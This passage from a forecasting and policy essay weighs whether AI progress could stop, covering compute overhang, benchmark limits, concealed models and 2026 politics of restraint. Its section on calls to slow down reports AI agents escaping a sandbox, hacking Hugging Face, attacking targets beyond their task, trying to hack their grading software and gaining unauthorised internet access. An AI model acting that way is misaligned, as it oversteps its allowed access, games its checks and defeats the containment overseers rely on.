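| A new method needs far less compute | Almost impossible to reverse | Open, and could end the stop |
| Chips spread too widely to track | Difficult to reverse | Open; failing companies might sell theirs off |
| Chip factories multiply | Difficult to reverse | Open, but slower if demand collapses |
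| Training runs split among small clusters | Difficult to reverse | Open |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult to reverse | Open, but a pause would leave existing models running |
| AI companies gain influence | Reversible | Less likely after a crash |
| States refuse inspections | Reversible | Could ease if rivals expect less from AI |

The main benefit would be that nobody could train a more dangerous model. Existing models would also have to be too weak at AI research to produce a better successor, or the stop would soon end. They might still help novices make biological weapons.

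Besides undermining fixed compute thresholds, algorithmic progress would keep making a later pause harder to enforce by reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model. If the best model took between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s to train and efficiency improved threefold a year, then five years later between 41 and about 410 of the same chips could train its equal in the same time. After about six to eight years, 16 would be enough, and these would fit inside the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. With tenfold yearly gains, this would take three to four years. The equivalent model might not be dangerous in Barnett's sense, but a slightly more capable one might need only slightly more hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor a lot of compute from the start or monitor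 more over time.

A long stop would give governments time to replace untracked chips, though a crash in chip sales would slow this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and every new chip reported its location, these chips would provide 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold after one year and 84% after two. If yearly sales stayed flat, they would provide only 38% after one year and 75% after five. The remaining untracked chips could still be enough for a large secret training run.

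### How an overhang builds up

Progress might also be unusually fast after a stop, because of overhang. Leicht describes two kinds, one of resources and one of adoption.

An overhang of resources builds up while AI stands still because other industries also pay for computing, energy and skilled staff, which keep getting cheaper or more plentiful. Developers cannot turn these resources into better models while an obstacle remains, such as a flaw in the current type of model. Once a new method removes it, they can use years of accumulated resources in a short time. Leicht asks readers to imagine that today's language models had appeared when computing was 100 times cheaper. Progress would have been much faster, and lawmakers would have had much less time to react. Developers would also have had less time. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains that gradual progress lets them find faults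 in fairly simple systems before they build much stronger ones.

An overhang of adoption builds up as more people come to rely on AI. Leicht points out that the faults of early language models did little harm because few people depended on them or gave them sensitive data. After a long plateau, a new model could reach hospitals and businesses that already had the software, habits and trust to use it immediately. Under the projections in the previous section, about 60% to 80% of American firms would be using AI five years after the share reached 22%. The new model might also have unfamiliar faults that existing safeguards miss, because safeguards designed for one kind of AI do not always work on another.

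In the 2023 debate about a pause, some participants opposed one because it would create a hardware overhang. After a stop, the overhang would already exist, so governments could not avoid it by declining to pause. But pausing when progress resumed would let it grow further. A government that used its new means to pause would therefore need a plan for lifting the pause gradually.

### A five-year stop in numbers

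The size of the overhang depends mainly on two rates. If chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of h each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of g, then after t years the same budget buys

(h × g)^t

times as much effective compute.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates growth of 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, faster than the older figure of 30%. At that rate, performance per dollar would rise by a factor of 7.3 in five years, or by a factor of 4.7 to 12.6 across the estimate's 90% confidence interval.

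Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary much more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the improvement at around threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two other sources with similar figures. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

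| Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency gain after five years | Combined with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.3 |
| 1.6-fold | 10 | 77 |
| Threefold | 243 | About 1,800 |
| Tenfold | 100,000 | About 730,000 |

At threefold a year, a training run that cost $500 million when progress stopped would cost about $280,000 five years later. A developer that still had $500 million to spend could then use 1,800 times as much effective compute. At the recent pace of fifteenfold a year, effective compute would take about 2.8 years to grow that much. After a restart, AI developers could therefore quickly make up almost three of the five years of growth they had missed, but they would still be well behind where uninterrupted growth would have taken them.

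They could not do so overnight. Developers could run better algorithms on chips they already own, but they would have to buy and install cheaper chips before benefiting from them. According to Epoch AI's trends page, the largest data centres take about two years to build, which would give governments some warning of the part of the jump that comes from new chips.

The higher estimates probably exaggerate what would happen at the frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability falls. Some of those savings come from distillation, which, as Ho notes, reduces the compute a small model needs without raising the best capability available. A new type of model might also benefit little from algorithms designed for the old one. If only cheaper chips carried over, the overhang would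 equal about nine months of recent growth.

A collapse in investment would lower both rates. Performance per dollar improves mainly when buyers move to a new generation of chips. It grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers shifted their spending to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. After a crash, buyers might keep their old chips for longer, and designers might develop fewer new ones. Prices could still fall, because Nvidia might have to cut its high margin.

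Efficiency would probably improve more slowly too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. In its experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured progress therefore came from making training runs bigger, and that part would end if runs stopped growing. Ho thinks better data matters as well. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on data, and they might not have that money after a crash.

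*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version in which capability C depends on algorithm quality A and training compute T. As long as A is smaller than T, C = A × T, so better algorithms help. Once A catches up with T, capability stays at T² until someone adds compute. The paper also suggests a less gloomy explanation, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their budgets were growing. In that case, they might find others if budgets stayed flat.

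If chips improved by 6% a year and efficiency by 1.6-fold a year, the combined gain over five years would be about 14-fold, or roughly one year of recent growth. A stop caused by a crash would therefore build up a much smaller overhang than one during which companies kept spending.

### Overhang in other technologies

An informal survey of other technologies casts doubt on the idea of overhang. The survey covered several hundred graphs, mostly from a database with 135 entries on cost and production and a set of 21 case studies of record performance. It counted a case as overhang only if progress followed a clear trend, paused for an outside reason such as a war or a ban, and then sped up because a key input had improved during the pause.

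Only the land speed record came close to returning to its earlier trend. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines developed for aircraft. It then rose very fast for two years. The survey gives several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers move to other fields, and suppliers improve an input more slowly after losing a major customer.

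This is better evidence about a pause than about a stop. The survey excluded halts with technical causes, and two of those ended in rapid growth. The capacity of optical cables stalled until engineers combined three changes, then caught up with its old trend. Particle accelerators also went through slow periods that ended when physicists found new designs. The new design explains the jump in both cases, so neither case shows that unused resources had piled up. But a government facing sudden progress would have little time to prepare, whatever the cause.

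The survey's explanations also don't all apply to a stop in AI progress. One is that governments left a ban partly in place, but a stop involves no ban. The loss of money and talent would matter after a crash, as would weaker demand for chips, since AI companies buy a large share of the advanced ones. The survey also does not count the pauses that ended without a jump, so it cannot be used to estimate the odds of a jump in AI. It is a reason to treat the five-year figures as what developers could use, and to doubt that they would use it all at once.

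### Who would pay for it

The means for a later pause would be easiest to build at a time when few people saw a need for them. A government can track chips most easily while a few companies make them and a few large data centres hold most of them, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes verification harder as hardware spreads. But Barnett and Scher consider support from decision-makers the most difficult hurdle for an off switch, and Carlsmith calls political will the main bottleneck. He hopes it will grow as AI begins to transform the world, but a stop might prevent that, and Leicht himself expects politicians to lose interest during a plateau.

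Leicht proposes spending on things that are useful under many forecasts. He wants regulators to have the expertise, access and tools to follow what developers are doing, with support from research organisations, nonprofits and businesses that evaluate AI. A team that can test models would notice if progress resumed. Even if progress never resumed, the team could still examine medical software or help defend hospitals against hackers, so a finance minister could fund it without believing in superintelligence.

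This works for only some of the measures on Barnett's list. Reports on capabilities and incidents would help with existing models, and chip tracking is already useful for enforcing export controls. But devices that distinguish training from ordinary use have little purpose unless a government expects to limit training, and discouraging small customers from buying chips would burden them for the sake of a pause that might never come. The case for both measures depends on the forecast that Leicht doesn't want to rely on.

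A government could compromise by paying for research on these devices during the stop and requiring them only when progress resumed. Research costs far less than refitting an industry, and if chip sales then grew as fast as they do now, the devices would cover most computing power within a year. But better algorithms would run on the old chips as soon as progress resumed, so a developer could train the first dangerous model before the new chips arrived.

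## Whether a stop could be recognised, and how likely one is

Governments would respond to a stop only once they believed it had happened. Nobody would be in a position to announce it, so governments would have to infer it from the absence of better models. They could easily be wrong, because tests can stop showing improvement while models still get better, and companies can keep their best models to themselves.

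### When tests stop registering progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, so once a model solves nearly all of them, its successors have little room to score higher. Flat scores can then mean either that models have stopped improving or that the test has become too easy. METR's time horizon has no formal maximum, but METR can only find the limit of a model's ability if the model fails some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on the result (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has since reached 16 hours, the level above which METR considers its tasks unreliable, so the suite could not reliably distinguish a stop at that level from further rapid progress.

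Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if a model has to succeed 80% or 95% of the time instead of half the time. Harder tasks would also help, but changing the tasks changes the measured trend. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, those for recent models rose, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

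Some newer measures have no fixed ceiling. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models worked on the problem separately with up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Gains this small would make it hard to tell whether the next model was any better.

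The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's figures are for base models, which have not yet had the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress. If perplexity stopped improving, it would therefore show only that one part of training had stalled.

Different measures also give very different results for the same models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark results with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real work inside the two companies. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing generally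 skilled programmers, who may take up to ten times as long as specialists. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic, because a computer can score all of them and few include penalties for mistakes. Progress on benchmarks could therefore stop while developers were still making AI more reliable in ordinary work.

Better products and falling prices could also hide a real stop. Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters, which developers could keep refining. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Researchers could afford thousands of attempts at problems that are now too expensive to try, so AI discoveries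 might keep making the news long after models had stopped improving.

### How long a gap would have to last

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it depends less on any one test. GPT-4 held the record on this index from March 2023 to February 2024. An official who checked in January 2024, after ten months without a better model, might have concluded that progress had stopped. The index later rose by about 15 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra and above the earlier trend.

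The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 was another false alarm. That month Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that time horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, down from about 185 days in 2024.

Since GPT-4 lost the record, the median time a model has spent at the top of Epoch's index has been about seven weeks. If new records arrive at random and the median wait is m, the chance of seeing none for a period t is

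P = 2^(−t/m)

The table compares the recent pace with an invented slowdown in which the median wait is six months.

| Time without a new record | Chance if the median wait is 7 weeks | Chance if the median wait is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 28% | 71% |
| 6 months | 8% | 50% |
| 1 year | 0.6% | 25% |
| 2 years | 0.003% | 6% |

A three-month gap between records would mean almost nothing. A six-month gap would be less significant than it looks, because at the recent pace there would be about 15 gaps in three years, and the chance that at least one of them lasted six months is about 70%. A full year without a record would be strong evidence that something had changed, because it would be about 170 times as likely after a stop as at the recent pace.

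However, a year's gap would be only four times as likely after a stop as in the slowdown. It would take almost four years for the evidence to favour a stop over the slowdown by 170 to one. An official could therefore rule out business as usual long before establishing that progress had stopped.

The formula is only a rough guide because releases aren't really random. A chip shortage, for example, could delay every developer at once and make long gaps more common. It can also be unclear whether a new model has beaten the record. Under Epoch's new scoring method, GPT-6 Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra equals Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but scores three points lower on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. If future models improved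 only slightly, evaluators might argue for months about whether the frontier had moved.

### Concealed progress

Everything so far concerns models that outsiders can test, but a company can develop a model further or use it internally without releasing it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was an intermediate case. In October, Zvi noted in *AI #192* that Google had announced it as the leader on a benchmark index before the public could use it.

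GPT-6 Astra held the public record on Epoch's index from early September until 9 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, one that finished training in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. The public record therefore went unbroken for about nine weeks while at least one company trained new models.

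These models also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. When METR counted models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

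Unreleased models could also hide a stop. A company with several of them could launch them one at a time, and its public models would keep improving for months after its researchers had run out of improvements.

From outside, a technical stop might look the same as an undeclared pause, in which companies quietly decide not to train a better model. The difference would matter because companies could end a pause whenever they liked. After a technical stop, developers would presumably keep paying for experiments and large training runs that failed to produce a better one. Outsiders could watch chip purchases and electricity use, but companies also use chips to serve customers, so a busy data centre doesn't prove that anyone is training a new model. Companies' own explanations might not settle the matter either, because a company that had run out of ideas might prefer to describe the lack of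 new models as caution, particularly if it had just sold shares to the public.

An inspector with access to internal test results, training records and staff could probably tell the two apart. METR had much of this access at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He also said outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. To confirm a complete stop,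 inspectors would need similar access to every frontier developer, including those in China.

### An S-curve and its predicted turning point

The most specific statistical case for a coming plateau is from February 2026. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

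h(d) = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here h is the time horizon of a model released on date d, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The curve stops accelerating at its inflection point, when h is half the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' fit placed this point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

Results from later models are strong evidence against this version. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, so its time horizon should already have been more than half the ceiling. The ceiling would then be at most about 7 hours on METR's newer tasks, but even the low end of the range for the early Mythos Preview was higher than that.

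Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model that separates a language model's basic ability, b, from the reasoning that developers have added since 2024, r:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Basic ability (b) and reasoning (r) both follow S-curves. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the model predicted that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026, then levels off. Only AI models released after that can therefore test the forecast properly, and METR's tasks can no longer measure those models reliably.

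Epoch's index provides an indirect test. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, though he doubts that it is very informative about real work. Fable 5.2 gained five points on GPT-6 Astra in about two months, well after the predicted turning point, so progress showed no sign of levelling off by November. However, an S-curve still rises steeply just after its inflection point, so a plateau in 2027 would still fit the model.

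The mathematics behind the model also fits the recent past poorly. Ge and colleagues prove a simplified result for k technologies that multiply one another's effects and pass their inflection points at equal intervals α. Between the first and last of these points, capability at time x is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp[−(α/2)(k − x/α)²]

so its proportional growth rate is k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero. METR's measured growth has instead sped up, from a doubling every seven months since 2019 to one every three months or so since 2024. The fitted model has more freedom than the simplified one, so this doesn't refute it.

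The statistical support was weak from the start. The simple S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential trend. But Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to minimise that error, whereas METR had minimised errors on a logarithmic scale. They also tested both curves on the few models used to fit them. They acknowledge these problems and say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

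Their more lasting point is that continued growth may depend on a new breakthrough each time an old source of progress runs out. Past data can't establish whether the next breakthrough will come.

### Limits on compute and money

Bogaart and colleagues report that growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year now. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

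Genewein and colleagues' estimates also suggest that flat spending would slow progress but not stop it. Investment in hardware has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If it levelled off, cheaper chips and better algorithms would still increase effective compute about 4.5-fold a year, compared with about elevenfold now.

Money was not an obvious constraint in 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. In October, Anthropic obtained a $63 billion debt deal for chips, but the autumn sell-off in AI shares makes later funding less certain. Electricity was also unlikely to stop progress soon, since the OECD paper's projections show it starting to limit training around 2030.

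METR looked for obstacles inside Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, data or compute would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this finding, because its understanding changed several times as it saw more detail. The finding is still some of the best available evidence against an imminent stop, because METR could see experiments that outsiders can't.

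The outlook beyond 2030 is less clear. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that progress will taper off if AI has not transformed the world by then. One reason to expect this is that investment growing 2.5-fold a year would multiply by almost 40 in four years and by about 1,500 in eight, which no economy could sustain unless AI made it grow much faster. But a taper would be a slowdown rather than a complete stop, and better algorithms could keep improving the most capable systems after spending had levelled off.

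Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but also that current methods might reach their "natural" limits by then. If AI begins to speed up its own development, growth could be faster than exponential for a while, but they expect practical obstacles to slow it eventually, producing an S-curve. They say nobody knows when those obstacles would take effect.

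### Slowing and stopping

Most of this evidence points to a possible slowdown. The supply of chips is growing more slowly than in 2023, investment can't grow at its current rate indefinitely, and individual methods eventually bring smaller gains. Naam's figures from OpenAI are weaker evidence even of a slowdown, because AI's performance on the company's own research still improved from June to October, though much more slowly than popular forecasts implied.

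A complete stop would require every route to a better model to fail. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to systems far beyond human ability: larger models, new kinds of model, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI research. If each route had an even chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be one in 16. In practice they would not be independent, because every route needs chips, money and skilled researchers. A severe financial crash could damage all four, so it is a more plausible cause of a stop than any single technical limit, but it would have to keep investment away for years.

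A slowdown is therefore considerably more likely than a complete stop, at least before 2030, and this should affect how officials interpret a long gap between records. Suppose they initially think a slowdown is five times as likely as a stop, and that a slowdown would mean a median of six months between records. After a year without a new record, the odds would still favour a slowdown by five to four, but after two years they would favour a stop by about three to one.

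## Whether support for restraint follows AI progress

Many people believed that AI progress had stalled, briefly in late 2024 and more widely after August 2025. They were wrong both times, but their reactions give some idea of what would follow a real stop. In 2026 the improvement was hard to miss, and the leading developers themselves began calling for a slowdown. If support for restraint depends on progress, it should have fallen while people believed in a stall and risen in 2026.

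### The reception of GPT-5

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains than expected from larger training runs. These doubts had little time to spread because OpenAI announced its second-generation reasoning model in December. The model beat previous results on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science by more than ten percentage points, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

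GPT-5 caused a bigger reaction in August 2025. The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and New Scientist concluded that progress was slowing. Faults in the launch made the model look worse than it was. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* lists a broken router (the software that chooses which version of the model answers a question), tight usage limits and unpopular changes to the model's personality.

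Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He thought the world might be in the best-case scenario, with leading models clustered around similar scores, and said predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as artificial general intelligence itself. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, said people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. These reactions resemble the complacency Leicht had predicted a plateau would bring.

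The belief came from a flawed comparison. Critics compared GPT-5 with rival models from the previous few months, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap from much older technology. They also relied on tests where GPT-4 had left little room for improvement. On one test of general knowledge, scores had risen from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, so GPT-5 could add only a few points. On a harder programming test, a late 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. GPT-5 was also not much larger than its predecessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was short of chips and had tried to make the model cheap to run.

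METR's time horizons allow a fairer comparison. At a 50% success rate, GPT-3 could handle tasks of nine seconds, GPT-4 tasks of five minutes and GPT-5 tasks of two hours and 17 minutes. The increase was about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Obsolete took as a sign of a relative slowdown. But the first increase took 34 months and the second took 29. The time horizon doubled every 6.7 months before GPT-4 and every 6.1 months afterward, so progress sped up slightly.

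It is less clear that the mistake changed any policy. Obsolete points out that President Trump soon allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. The Financial Times quoted analysts who thought Washington no longer saw general AI as a risk and now wanted American chips and models to dominate the world market. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, agreed that officials were drawing the wrong lesson but said the administration had put market share first for months. It had already struck a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, for example. He thought GPT-5 gave officials a new talking point for a policy they had already chosen.

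Sacks's later statements support this reading. By November 2026 nobody could plausibly claim that AI had stalled, yet he still opposed new rules, now for a different reason. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called such rules "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford the fixed costs and small ones could not.

### What passed after GPT-5

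On 29 September 2024, before the first reports of a stall in AI progress, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill, although the Consumer Technology Association had urged him to oppose it. GPT-5 had come out less than eight weeks earlier, and many people believed that progress had stalled. The two bills differed too much for this to show that doubt about AI helps regulators, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that such doubt prevents regulation.

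New York's RAISE Act is a weaker case. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 was released, so most of the political work was already done. Governor Hochul signed it that December despite the talk of a stall, and signed the final, amended version the following March.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for doing so. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The proposal came closer to a pause than any other measure that gained support that autumn, but signing required no sacrifice and did not oblige any government to act.

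Opponents of regulation also kept trying to block it. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* notes that the Senate had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws before Trump signed his main budget bill in July 2025. In September a Republican congressman proposed a temporary ban instead. The campaign group Demand Progress then commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters and published it in December. Among Democrats, 61% said that a vote for such a ban would count against a member of Congress from their own party, and 68% of independents said the same about Democratic members. Demand Progress has a position on the issue, but there is no sign in the answers that talk of a stall had made these voters indifferent.

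State politicians could therefore finish passing transparency laws during several months of doubt about AI, though neither law restricts what companies may train. A real stop would be a harder test because it would last for years, so campaigners would have to start new bills as well as finish old ones.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted modest rules. According to Quartz, he proposed transparency laws, export controls on chips and gradual regulation that would gain time without stopping progress. He named SB 53 and the RAISE Act as early templates. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

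In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

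OpenAI then paused its own work twice. In August it halted frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because an internal model had bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

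OpenAI later described the September pause as coming at "a real competitive cost". The pause may have hurt OpenAI less than that suggests, because it could have used chips freed from training to serve paying users. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 version of ChatGPT. In the same report, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival developers would join.

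In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them.

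A stop would remove the first reason and weaken the second. Nobody was hurt in the attack, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If AI stopped improving, those more capable agents would never exist.

He also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about such behaviour by studying them. Current models are far more useful for this research. His argument depends on how capable AI is, not how fast it is improving, so it would still apply after a stop. But a stop would give researchers the same extra time without anyone having to agree to a pause.

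### The proposals of November and December

Both companies returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it to research better models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects will continue during the delay, making up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic may extend the delay in January.

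Some readers dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The delay is harder to dismiss that way because Anthropic announced it after the sale. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a race in which the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

He also wants Congress to pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, and government power to slow frontier development. Under the limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. After a stop, the last two elements would have almost nothing to restrain, but the first three would still be useful for existing models.

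In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) notes that OpenAI expects these limits to change as confidence in safety techniques grows. The proposal would have no effect if AI progress stopped below the first threshold.

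None of this amounts to support for a general pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that developers can make it safe. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown.

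Senator Sanders is closer to Lifland's position. On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar presented a superintelligence bill that includes a pause and prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it had little chance in a Republican Congress. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

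He made the case again in a Senate speech on 2 December, much of it about harm that existing AI can do. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he cited the British prime minister's statement that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. He also pointed to the local votes against data centres. He could still make these arguments after a stop, but they support a pause on new models less directly than his warnings about superintelligence do.

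### The refusal in Washington

President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing was not receptive either. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

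On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for internal and external reviews of their work. VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that Congress had still not passed a new law, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. They report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely.

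Fast progress therefore strengthened the arguments both for and against restraint. It made Amodei more worried about losing control of AI, but it made a lead over China look more valuable to Trump. A stop would weaken both arguments, which is one reason its effect on support for a pause is hard to predict.

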